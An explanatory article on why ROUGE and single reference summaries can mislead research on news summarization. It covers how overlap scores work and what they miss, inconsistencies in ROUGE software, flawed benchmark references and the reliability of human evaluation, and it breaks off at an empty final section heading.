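# Why automated metrics can mislead research on single-document summarization, and what human evaluation needs to capture

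## The task, the scores and the charge against them

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to turn a text into a shorter one that conveys its important content. Single-document summarization works from one source, typically a news article. Multi-document summarization, which draws on several texts about the same topic, is a separate task with its own difficulties.

Researchers need a way to tell whether a new summarization program is better than the last. Paying people to grade thousands of summaries is expensive, so the field has mostly relied on ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. ROUGE measures how much the words of a machine summary overlap with those of a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same text. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that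 both summaries contain in the same order. Papers usually report all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

Retkowski (2023), in *The Current State of Summarization*, argued that the focus on automated metrics now brought little benefit and might be leading researchers in the wrong direction. Whether that is right depends first on what makes a summary good, and then on what the scores measure.

### Many good summaries of one text

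An extractive summary copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive summary rephrases them. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives an example of rephrasing: from an article about Manchester United's 3-1 win over Aston Villa, the paper's program wrote that Manchester United "beat" Aston Villa, a word it had not copied. Copying is easier and keeps the grammar and most of the facts intact. Rephrasing lets a program merge and generalize, but it can also introduce errors. In another of the paper's examples, the source reports that Nigeria's newly elected president expected his administration to "thwart criminals", and a simpler program wrote that the administration would be able to destabilize the country's economy. That summary lacks faithfulness, because the source does not support what it says. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which means being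 true about the world, whether or not the source contains the fact.

No article has a single correct summary. The news articles that See and colleagues used average 39 sentences, and there are 9,139 ways to pick three sentences from an article of that length. Most of those selections would be poor summaries, but many would be adequate, and rephrasing adds more options. The human reference for a story about people-smuggling described a CNN investigation that had uncovered the business inside a smuggling ring. See and colleagues point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary, yet it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

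Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, measured how much people differ in what they choose to summarize. They asked workers to summarize 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and to highlight the sentences they had based their summaries on. Five workers between them highlighted an average of 5.4 sentences per article, but at least three of the five agreed on an average of only 0.6. When the researchers supplied three questions that the summary had to answer, that figure rose to 1.4. Some of the disagreement therefore came from not knowing what the reader wanted, but a fair amount remained even after the workers had been told.

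### Two news benchmarks and a stubborn baseline

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases on which different groups can compare their systems. The most popular one for summarization, CNN/Daily Mail, was adapted from a dataset built to test reading comprehension. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail* because both websites printed bullet points beside their stories. They blanked out one name in a bullet point to make a question that a program could answer from the article. For *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) put the names back, joined each story's bullets in their original order and treated the result as a reference summary of several sentences. The version that See and colleagues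 used has 287,226 article–summary pairs for training and 11,490 for testing, and a typical reference has 56 words and punctuation marks in three or four sentences.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum, short for "extreme summarization", because they thought existing collections favored copying. They gathered 226,711 BBC articles, each opening with a one-sentence introduction by a professional writer, usually the article's author. They removed that sentence and used it as the reference. About 36% of the distinct words in XSum references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% in the CNN and *Daily Mail* collections. The share is 83% for pairs of consecutive words, compared with roughly 54%. In their sample article, a middle-aged man and a young girl die when a small recreational plane comes down on a named beach near Lisbon.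 In the reference, these details become a man and a child, a light aircraft and a beach in Portugal.

Systems tested on CNN/Daily Mail are usually compared with Lead-3, a baseline that returns the first three sentences of the article and involves no learning. It is hard to beat. See and colleagues measured Lead-3 at 40.34 on ROUGE-1 and their own best model at 39.53. Two years later, Kryściński and colleagues scored thirteen systems from 2017 and 2018 and found that the best reached 41.59, compared with 40.24 for Lead-3. They concluded that progress had stagnated.

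See and colleagues offer two explanations for the opening's high score. One is that reporters put the news first, so the opening of an article may be a good summary. When Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the important sentences in 100 articles, nearly 60% of the selections fell in the first third. The other explanation is that ROUGE favors copying the opening, because a program that rephrases will rarely use the same words as the single reference summary. Both are probably true, and ROUGE scores alone can't show how much each contributes. Copying the opening doesn't work on XSum, where Narayan and colleagues found that the first remaining sentence scores 16.30, hardly more than the 15.16 of a sentence chosen at random.

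### How a system paper worked

Between about 2017 and 2022, most papers that introduced a new summarizer followed much the same routine, and See and colleagues' paper is a good example. They trained a neural network on the article–summary pairs, adjusting it to give a higher probability to each next word of the reference. Training took a little over three days on one graphics processor. The network then wrote a summary for every article in the test set. They computed ROUGE for each summary against its reference, averaged the results and reported the averages in a table alongside those of earlier papers.

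Nallapati and colleagues had scored 35.46 on ROUGE-1, about four points lower than See and colleagues, but they used a version of the text in which codes replaced people's names. Lead-3 scored between 1.1 and 2.0 points higher on the text with names, depending on the variant of ROUGE. See and colleagues allowed for that difference and claimed an advance of at least 2 points. They also reported METEOR, an overlap score that gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases, but no human judgments.

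Human evaluation was common, though far from universal. Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020), in *FFCI*, reviewed 111 summarization papers from 2017 to 2020 and found that more than 95% used ROUGE and 64% included some form of human evaluation. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, counted only papers that presented a new system and found that just 58 of 105 used human judges to compare systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found human evaluation in a higher share, 39 of 55 recent papers. None of the 39 included a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

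Headline claims tended to concern the scores. *PEGASUS* (2019) announced state-of-the-art results on all 12 of its datasets, though it also reported human evaluations in which its summaries matched human performance on several of them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed conference papers in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* and found that the average reported gain on CNN/Daily Mail was only 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. A difference of that size can be statistically significant because the test set is large. See and colleagues, for example, reported a margin of error of at most 0.25 points for their average scores. To know whether readers would notice the difference, we have to compare scores with people's judgments.

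### Correlation and agreement

Researchers usually make that comparison by calculating a correlation. Suppose four systems, A to D, score 38, 39, 40 and 41 on ROUGE-1, and readers give them average ratings of 3.1, 3.6, 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5. In five of the six possible pairs, the system with the higher score also has the higher rating. In the sixth, B and C, the order is reversed. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau, a common measure of correlation, is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means that scores and readers rank the systems identically, 0 means that the scores do not help predict the readers' ranking, and −1 means that the two rankings are exactly opposite. Pearson's correlation, the other common measure, also takes into account the size of the gaps between systems.

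This example is at system level, meaning that it compares how good systems are on average. A researcher can run the same calculation at summary level, comparing the quality of several summaries of one article, and the two results can differ a good deal. Testing a metric against human judgments at either level is called meta-evaluation.

Human judgments are a useful standard only to the extent that annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement overstates their reliability, because two annotators who answer at random will still match some of the time, so researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of ten summaries is faithful, yes and no come up equally often, and they agree on eight. They disagree on 20% of the summaries, and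 chance would have them disagree on about half, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. (The full formula adds a correction for small samples, which makes it 0.62.) If each had instead said yes nine times out of ten, eight matches would be about what chance would produce, and alpha would drop to about zero.

Agreement values are often low in practice. Steen and Markert recruited 60 annotators for each of two tasks, judging the coherence and the repetitiveness of summaries of 100 articles, and got alphas between 0.18 and 0.43. Yet when they split the judgments into two halves with no annotators or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 or above. Differences between individual annotators largely cancel out in the average. This result calls for some caution because the study compared only four systems and the references, which differed widely in coherence.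 Still, low agreement about single summaries does not by itself make a ranking of systems worthless.

### Retkowski's argument

See and colleagues' network learned to summarize from one benchmark's pairs of articles and references. By 2023, large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could summarize an article when a user asked. They had learned from many kinds of text and then been trained further to follow instructions.

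Retkowski, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, surveyed this shift without running experiments of his own. He observed that automatic scores no longer matched readers' judgments. He cited Goyal, Li and Durrett, who found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of specialized systems with higher automatic scores. He also cited *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), in which judges rated language models' summaries on a par with ones that freelance writers had produced for the study. That paper blamed poor reference summaries for earlier misjudgments. Retkowski also collected complaints about weak correlation between metrics and human judgment, low agreement among annotators, and differences in length and style that make summaries hard to compare. *SummEval* (Fabbri and Kryściński, 2020) had already criticized the field's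 lack of consensus on how to evaluate summaries.

He concluded that, for single documents, "the focus on improving automated metrics has diminishing returns and might even misdirect" researchers. "Improving automated metrics" could mean raising systems' scores on the metrics or designing better metrics. His text gives some support to both readings, since he also notes that newer metrics had barely improved on the correlation of older ones. The complaint about chasing scores is broader and matters more for how people build summarizers.

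He recommended instead improving the protocols for human evaluation and exploring "self-evaluation" by language models. For human evaluation he pointed to Liu and colleagues, who break content down into single facts so that annotators have less to interpret. For self-evaluation he relied on two studies, neither of which, as he describes them, was about summaries. In one, on machine translation, language models' ratings of translations agreed with people's better than any other automatic metric did. The other found that language models could assess their own answers. Rating other systems' summaries is a different ability from checking one's own draft, because a model may miss errors in its draft for the same reasons it made them.

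He also asked for more targeted evaluation, for example of factuality, because language models still invented things. Much of what he meant by factuality is faithfulness, as defined above. A general score can miss faithfulness errors, since a summary may match its reference almost word for word but get the one important name wrong.

The argument's claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can directly test the claim that score gains no longer track quality by comparing systems whose ROUGE scores differ by a realistic amount and seeing which one readers prefer. The words "no longer" matter because ROUGE might once have separated bad systems from decent ones and failed only when most systems became decent.

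Even if that is so, pursuing the scores might merely waste effort rather than misdirect it. It misdirects effort if it makes summaries worse or draws researchers away from problems, such as faithfulness, that deserved the work. Retkowski says only that it "might", and offers little direct evidence. The Lead-3 results do suggest how it could happen. If copying the opening sentences earns good scores, a team that chooses among designs by score will tend to end up with designs that copy.

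Even if every complaint about ROUGE is correct, better human protocols and self-evaluation might not work better. Careful human evaluation is slow, and when annotator agreement has an alpha of only 0.2, the ratings are a weak standard for judging any single summary. A language model costs little to run and is consistent, but it may make the same errors consistently or overrate its own writing. Detecting these problems requires human judgments good enough to check the model against.

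## How ROUGE counts overlap and what it misses

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) stands in for human judges. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) would take more than 3,000 hours. The US standards agency NIST sponsored DUC, a series of contests for summarization programs. A computer can count overlapping words almost instantly, and anyone can check the result by hand on a short sentence.

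### Counting shared n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To compute ROUGE-N, a program lists the n-grams in the reference and in the candidate, which is the machine summary under evaluation, and counts the matches. When an n-gram occurs several times, the number of matches is the smaller of its two counts. A candidate that consists of "the" seven times over therefore gets only two matches with a reference that contains "the" twice. The program then calculates:

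- recall = matches / number of n-grams in the reference
- precision = matches / number of n-grams in the candidate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone, which suited DUC because every summary in a task had the same target length. Papers on CNN/Daily Mail normally report F1, which combines precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two.

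Suppose the reference is "The court rejected the appeal on Monday" and a machine writes "The court accepted the appeal on Monday". Each sentence has seven words, and six of them match: "the" twice, "court", "appeal", "on" and "Monday". Precision and recall are both 6/7, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.86, or 86 on the scale that papers use. For ROUGE-2, each sentence has six pairs of consecutive words. The machine's sentence lacks "court rejected" and "rejected the" but contains the other four pairs, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Both scores are very high, even though the summary reports the opposite of what happened.

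Now suppose the machine writes "Judges dismissed the challenge". This is accurate, though it leaves out the day. It shares only the word "the" with the reference, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/7 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.18. No pair of consecutive words matches, so ROUGE-2 is 0.

### Word order and ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that the candidate and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this subsequence has L words, the reference has m and the candidate has n, then recall is L/m and precision is L/n. The sentence with "accepted" shares six words with the reference in the same order ("the court the appeal on Monday"), so it scores 0.86 again. "Judges dismissed the challenge" shares only "the" and scores 0.18.

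To compute ROUGE-L for summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that belong to at least one of the common subsequences, so the order of the sentences doesn't affect the score. If the reference is "A fire destroyed the warehouse. Nobody was hurt." and the candidate has the same two sentences in reverse, ROUGE-L is a perfect 1. If a program instead treats each text as a single string of eight words, the longest common subsequence is only five words, and the score drops to 0.63.

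### Several references

When a text has several reference summaries, Lin scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score. Lin's software also leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score against the rest, and averages the results. It does this because researchers also want to score the human writers, and a writer whose summary is one of the references can only be compared with the others. A candidate that scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 against three references gets (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.43.

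Not everyone follows this rule. Lin's paper also gives a formula that pools the n-grams of all the references, so a phrase counts for more if several people used it. *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021) describes ROUGE using the pooled formula, while Lightning AI's Python component *ROUGE Score* keeps the best match by default. The difference doesn't matter on CNN/Daily Mail or XSum, which have one reference per article.

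### What the count leaves out

The table adds two more candidates for the same reference, "The court rejected the appeal on Monday". All the scores are F1.

| Candidate | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court accepted the appeal on Monday | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| The court did not reject the appeal on Monday | No | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| The court | Not a statement | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
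| Judges dismissed the challenge | Yes | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The only accurate sentence comes last, behind a two-word fragment.

Negation lowers the score only slightly because "not" is one word among nine. Many researchers apply stemming, which strips endings so that "reject" matches "rejected". This raises the ROUGE-1 score of the false sentence containing "did not reject" from 0.75 to 0.88. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of debate summaries, similarly warns that standard metrics can give a high score to a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support.

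Paraphrasing lowers the ROUGE score of a correct summary. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares the summary "It is freezing today" with the reference "The weather is cold today". They share only the words "is" and "today", so ROUGE-1 recall is 0.4 and ROUGE-2 recall is 0.

Lin used the reference "police killed the gunman" to show that ROUGE-2 can miss a reversal of roles. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores the accurate summary higher, at 0.75 against 0.5, but this works only if that summary keeps the reference's word order. The false summary "the gunman killed police" scores 1 on ROUGE-1, 0.33 on ROUGE-2 and 0.5 on ROUGE-L, while the true summary "the gunman was killed by police" scores only 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for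 Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) made the general point that n-gram overlap does not reflect whether a summary relates people and things to one another correctly.

ROUGE also gives every word the same weight. Deutsch and Roth examined which words produce the matches in CNN/Daily Mail summaries from two abstractive systems. Function words such as "the" and "of" made up 48.4% of the ROUGE-1 matches, and words that indicate the topic, mostly nouns and verbs, made up 75.0%. These categories overlap because a "the" can be part of a noun phrase. Only 6.7% of the matches belonged to a matching combination of a verb with its subject or object, the category closest to a shared piece of information. In the "accepted" sentence above, three of the six matches are "the", "the" and "on", and the other three are topic words. None belongs to a matching combination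 because the verb is different.

Deutsch and Roth conclude that ROUGE is better at estimating whether two summaries discuss the same topic than at measuring how much information they share. The 6.7% makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because even if we compared the court sentence with itself, only three of its seven words ("court", "rejected" and "appeal") would count as information. Their other analysis doesn't have this weakness, because it relies on experts who had marked which phrases expressed the same fact. On average, at most 25% of the ROUGE-1 matches came from such phrases. However, each of those summaries covered about ten articles, so the figure may be different for single documents.

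Coherence hardly affects the scores. Shuffling a summary's sentences leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged, and ROUGE-L too if the program respects sentence breaks. ROUGE-2 can change only where a pair of words spans two sentences. A summary could begin with "He was released on Tuesday" and name the man two sentences later with almost no effect on its score.

Length strongly affects ROUGE scores. Adding words to a summary can never lower its recall, so a program that returned the whole article would have very high recall. Precision favors concise summaries even if they miss relevant details, as *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes. F1 combines the two, but it can still reward unnecessary words. By its formula, an extra word raises the expected ROUGE-1 F1 whenever its chance of matching the reference summary is more than half the current score. At 0.40, roughly the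 score of Lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail, adding any word with more than a one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not a reader needs that word.

If the reference is very short, a long candidate can't score well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studied ROUGE-L as a test of whether language models had answered factual questions correctly, with a pass mark of 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently scored below that, whether or not they were correct. Summaries are usually closer in length to their references, so the effect is milder in summarization.

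### What Lin's validation established

Lin tested ROUGE against human judgments that DUC had already collected. For single-document summaries of about 100 words, the judgments covered 149 summaries from each of 12 systems in 2001 and 295 from each of 14 systems in 2002. The judges compared each machine summary with one human summary. They went through the human summary in small units, each a sentence or part of one, and estimated how much of each unit's content the machine summary expressed. The machine summary's coverage score was the average of these estimates.

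Lin then calculated Pearson's correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average coverage. With one reference, ROUGE-2 reached 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. ROUGE-L did about as well, with 0.83 and 0.99, while ROUGE-1 reached 0.76 and 0.98. Extra references helped slightly, raising ROUGE-2's correlation to 0.87 on the 2001 data.

This was good evidence for Lin's purpose. Contest organizers want to know which systems convey more of the important content on average, and ROUGE ranked the systems much as the judges did, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Twelve systems is a small sample, and by the usual approximation a correlation of 0.84 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95, though the 2002 result makes the lower end less likely. Lin also reported weaker results for 100-word summaries of several documents, where ROUGE-2 with one reference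 correlated with human judgments at between 0.55 and 0.83, depending on the year.

These figures can mislead when applied to a different kind of system. Over, Dang and Harman (2007), in *DUC in context*, recall that programs often produced news summaries largely by extraction. Lin's own results hint at this. ROUGE-9 counts only runs of nine identical words, yet it correlated with coverage at 0.65 in 2001 and 0.97 in 2002. A machine and a person would rarely produce the same nine words in a row unless both had taken them from the article.

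Word overlap is a much safer sign of shared content when a system copies from the article. If an extractive summary contains the words "rejected the appeal", they almost certainly come from a sentence in which somebody rejected an appeal. All extractive systems also use the article's wording, so ROUGE's penalty for paraphrase affects them about equally and doesn't change their ranking. An abstractive system can write "accepted" where the article has "rejected", and some abstractive systems rephrase far more than others. ROUGE may therefore rank a system that mostly copies above one that writes a better summary.

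Coverage is also only part of quality. It measures how much of the reference's content a summary conveys, so a summary can have bad grammar or invented facts without a lower coverage score. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, points out that scrambling the order of a summary's units wouldn't change its coverage score either. In Graham's analysis of DUC 2004 judgments, one common form of ROUGE-2 recall correlated at 0.90 with coverage but at only 0.51 with ratings of linguistic quality.

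Lin's ROUGE-N measured recall on summaries with a common target length, but most papers since have reported F1 on summaries of any length. The 2004 correlation figures don't show how well that score ranks abstractive systems, so researchers needed new correlation studies to find out.

### Different programs, different scores

A score with known faults could still be useful for comparisons if everyone computed it the same way. To check whether researchers did, Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, searched about 100,000 papers on machine learning and language processing and identified 2,834 that had computed ROUGE. Only 5% of these listed their settings, and only 35% cited the software package they had used. Of those citations, 76% were to packages with scoring errors.

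Grusky classed 20% of the papers as reproducible. A paper qualified if it named its package and settings, named a package that has no settings, or had published code containing a complete ROUGE evaluation. Grusky contrasts the 20% with the 39% of psychology studies that a well-known project replicated. The two figures measure different things, because the psychologists repeated the experiments, while Grusky judged whether a paper gave enough detail to repeat the calculation and did not run the code.

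To see how much the missing details matter, Grusky scored the same Lead-3 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles under different settings. The table shows how some of these settings changed the score, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Change from the standard calculation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove function words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
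| Ignore sentence breaks | none | none | −11.17 |
| Split sentences at every period | none | none | −3.44 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *For comparison: average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone changes Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score by more than three times the average gap between leading models, and Grusky suspects that about half of all published scores include it. The reported ROUGE-1 scores of PEGASUS and BART, two well-known models from about the same time, are only 0.01 apart, but it seems that only the PEGASUS team applied stemming. The exact effect on these models would differ from the effect on Lead-3, but nobody can tell from the published numbers which model did better. When a team runs its own system and its baselines through one program with the same settings, much of the distortion should cancel out. The distortion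 does the most harm when a team copies earlier scores from other papers, which is common practice.

Grusky also tested 17 unofficial packages against Lin's original program on about 13,000 articles. Only one matched it throughout, and it came bundled with a faulty package of the same name. In a Microsoft package popular for scoring image captions, a programmer had apparently confused two settings, so recall counted for more than precision. This mistake raises Lead-3's ROUGE-L score by 1.21 points.

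However, "scoring errors" vary widely. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* counts as faulty, but without stemming, its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores matched the original on every article. Its default ROUGE-L scores differed on 97% of articles because that version ignores sentence breaks. The package also has a ROUGE-L version that respects sentence breaks, and its scores matched the original on every article without stemming. With stemming, between 6% and 19% of scores differed from the original, excluding the default ROUGE-L. Grusky's test counts any difference, however small, so these percentages don't show how much a paper's average scores would change.

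Grusky also cannot identify which published results are wrong. The paper's estimate that more than 2,000 papers are affected assumes that papers citing no ROUGE package used faulty ones as often as papers that cite one. This is plausible but impossible to check, because the papers don't say which package they used, an omission Grusky criticizes.

The software is still heavily used. Hugging Face, whose tools many AI researchers rely on, offers a ROUGE metric that simply runs Google's code. The version of Google's package that Grusky tested is still the latest. According to code.gouv.fr's *rouge-score* page, the package had about a million downloads in one month, some four years after that release.

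As a demonstration, Grusky compared a "model" called Rogue-3 with the best systems on CNN/Daily Mail. It scored 73.89 on ROUGE-1, while the strongest real competitor scored 47.78. Rogue-3 was just the Lead-3 baseline, scored using a popular package with a bug that makes it treat every character as a word. Most English texts contain much the same letters, so nearly any two summaries will overlap heavily when scored this way. Counting letters instead of words would raise the score of "Judges dismissed the challenge" from 0.18 to 0.57.

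A jump that large would make any reviewer suspicious, so Rogue-3 is not evidence that published scores are inflated by nearly that much. Errors of one or two points are more worrying because they look just like real improvements.

### The case for keeping it

Most of the problems Grusky found are failures of reporting and software, which researchers can fix by naming the package, version and settings, and by rescoring earlier systems' summaries instead of copying old numbers. Grusky accepts that metrics like ROUGE can't replace high-quality human evaluation, but says they have the advantage of being "perfectly reproducible and comparable, in theory". Two laboratories that run the same program with the same settings on the same summaries should get the same ROUGE score, while two groups of annotators seldom agree so closely.

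ROUGE is also quick to compute, so a team can score thousands of summaries after every change to its program, which would be impractical with human judges. The calculation is easy to inspect because anyone who doubts a score can list the words that matched. If a change in the code makes a summarizer wander off topic or stop after three words, the team will usually see the problem in the ROUGE scores the same day. Detecting such failures is much easier than deciding which of two fluent summarizers is better.

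## Why one reference summary is a weak standard

Even a perfect measure of shared meaning, used in place of ROUGE, would show only how close a summary comes to one particular reference. It would match "Judges dismissed the challenge" with "The court rejected the appeal", and it would give no credit if "accepted" replaced "rejected". But a summary would still gain nothing by including a main point that the reference left out, and it would score higher for repeating a mistake in the reference.

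Kryściński and colleagues give an example from CNN/Daily Mail in which the reference summary is about why the footballer Michael Carrick deserves a place in the England team, but ends with a link to a different story, about a Christmas party. Even a metric that compared summaries with this reference perfectly would give a lower score to any summary that left out the party.

### Importance depends on the reader

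Most references have no such obvious flaw, but another competent writer would have chosen different content. In the highlighting study by Kryściński and colleagues, articles averaged 16.6 sentences, and at least three of five workers agreed on only 0.63 of them on average. The average rose to 1.39 when workers had three questions to answer.

The paper's vote counts imply that each worker highlighted only about 1.6 sentences per article without the questions and 1.9 with them. Agreement was therefore about 40% of what it would have been if all five workers had made identical choices without the questions, and 75% with them. Random highlighting without the questions would have produced agreement on only about 0.13 sentences, so the workers' choices overlapped more than chance would explain. But all five agreed on only about three sentences across the 100 articles without the questions, and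 about 25 with them.

One article reported that nobody had bought the giant letters from the old Yankee Stadium at an auction. Two workers saw questions about when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when the letters had gone up. They wrote nearly interchangeable summaries, each naming the owner and giving the dates 1976 and 2008. Of two workers who didn't see the questions, one mentioned that the auction house was also selling Mets memorabilia, and the other mentioned the minimum estimate of $300,000.

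Some of this improvement was inevitable, because people looking for the same three answers will highlight the same sentences. But real readers have questions too, so a sentence's importance depends on what they already know and want to find out. The benchmarks don't specify a reader, but the journalist who wrote the bullet points had one in mind, perhaps a website visitor deciding whether to read on. A summarizer that serves a different reader equally well will get a lower score.

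Systems can guess which sentences in a news article matter, because most of the important ones come early. People found only about 15% of them in the last third of an article. Systems relied on the opening far more than the references did. When Kryściński and colleagues used Lead-3, the first three sentences of each article, as the reference, their thirteen systems scored between 52 and 79 on ROUGE-1, compared with 40 to 42 against the human references. Any two systems' summaries also overlapped much more with each other than with the references. The researchers suggest that the systems had all learned the same easy patterns, or that the references were too loosely connected to the articles to teach them anything better.

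### References with faults of their own

Kryściński and colleagues used simple text patterns to search references for stray links, placeholder text and leftover web code. They found such faults in 0.47% of the CNN/Daily Mail training examples, 5.92% of the validation examples and 4.19% of the test examples. In Newsroom, a larger collection from 38 news outlets, the rate was about 3.2% in each part. These figures include only faults the patterns could catch. Even so, a fault in about one test reference in 24 won't change the average score much, and every system is scored against the same faulty references.

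A much more common problem in XSum is reference summaries that say things the article doesn't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 articles from the test set, each with its reference summary and summaries from four systems. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any unsupported words. They labeled a passage "intrinsic" if it misrepresented something in the article and "extrinsic" if it added information. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words.

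By this test, 76.9% of the human references were unfaithful. Additions appeared in 73.1% of them and misrepresentations in 7.4%. The rate for the four systems ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, so the references were about as unfaithful as the summaries they were used to evaluate. The annotators agreed well on the references, with a kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.71. Each annotator marked about 1.2 additions per reference, and the marked passages averaged seven words, so the additions were not trivial.

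XSum uses an article's introductory sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the article. A journalist who has given a year or a full name in the introduction may not repeat it later, so the reference can contain facts that the remaining text lacks. Some of the many reference words that don't occur in the article must come from these missing facts, rather than from the heavy rephrasing they seemed to indicate.

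Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them. The systems' additions usually weren't true. Even the most faithful system included unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries, and only 7.8% of all its summaries were unsupported but true. In one example, both the reference and a fifth system's summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The system got credit for matching the year, although its summary was about "Zac Goldwin", a politician who doesn't exist. These systems are now obsolete, but anyone who scores a new model on XSum still uses the same references.

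Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the references alongside model summaries for 100 articles from each benchmark. Three workers judged whether each summary was faithful and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. They found only 37% of XSum references faithful, compared with 57% of the summaries by PEGASUS and 97% of those by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. CNN/Daily Mail references did better on faithfulness, at 84%, but their coherence averaged 3.20, while Instruct Davinci's averaged 4.15. The low coherence isn't surprising, because these references are separate bullet points joined together. In one reference about a handbag, the brand name, Hermès, appeared only at the end, with no clear connection to the rest.

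The same study comes close to testing the perfect measure imagined above. Besides ROUGE-L, it included BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context, and BLEURT, a language model that Google trained to predict human ratings. These more sophisticated metrics helped very little when the references were unfaithful. On XSum, Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of systems and the systems' faithfulness ratings was −0.27 for ROUGE-L, −0.23 for BERTScore and −0.08 for BLEURT. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the references are more faithful, tau was between 0.54 and 0.56 for all three.

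### Summaries written for the purpose

An obvious remedy for poor references is to pay for better ones. Zhang and colleagues tested applicants on five articles and hired six freelance writers who had experience writing blog posts or product descriptions. Three writers summarized each of 100 articles, half from each benchmark, in about 50 words. The writers were told to imagine they were updating a newsletter's subscribers. They were paid $4 per summary, each of which took an estimated 12 to 15 minutes. For XSum, they saw the full article, including the introductory sentence.

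Crowd workers then rated 100 of the new summaries. The table compares them with the earlier ratings, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

When the researchers recalculated ROUGE-L on XSum articles using the freelancers' summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. This was a small initial test, but it shows that poor references cause part of ROUGE's apparent failure.

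The table also shows that whether a model "beats people" depends on which human-written text it is compared with. Instruct Davinci easily beat the benchmark references, which had not been written as summaries, but roughly tied with people who had set out to write one. In a direct comparison, six annotators read 100 pairs of summaries, matched for length, and overall preferred the model and the writers equally often.

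That tie hides differences in taste. Annotators agreed on which summary was better little more than chance would predict (alpha = 0.07), and individual annotators consistently favored either the model's summaries or the writers'. The two kinds were easy to tell apart, since the passages copied from the article averaged 12.1 words in Instruct Davinci's summaries and 2.1 in the writers'. The researchers had expected the writers' rephrasing to fit more information into the same space, but annotators found the writers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time. One freelance writer who also served as an annotator rephrased heavily when writing but preferred the model's summaries in 57% of cases.

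A model that matches these writers has matched six people working for about 15 minutes per article, which is not the limit of human ability. The result also depends on the writers, the models and the task. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) also commissioned new summaries, for longer and more varied material. These summaries beat those of five models from 2026 on informativeness and faithfulness, by a wider margin than the original references did.

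### What happens when the reference changes

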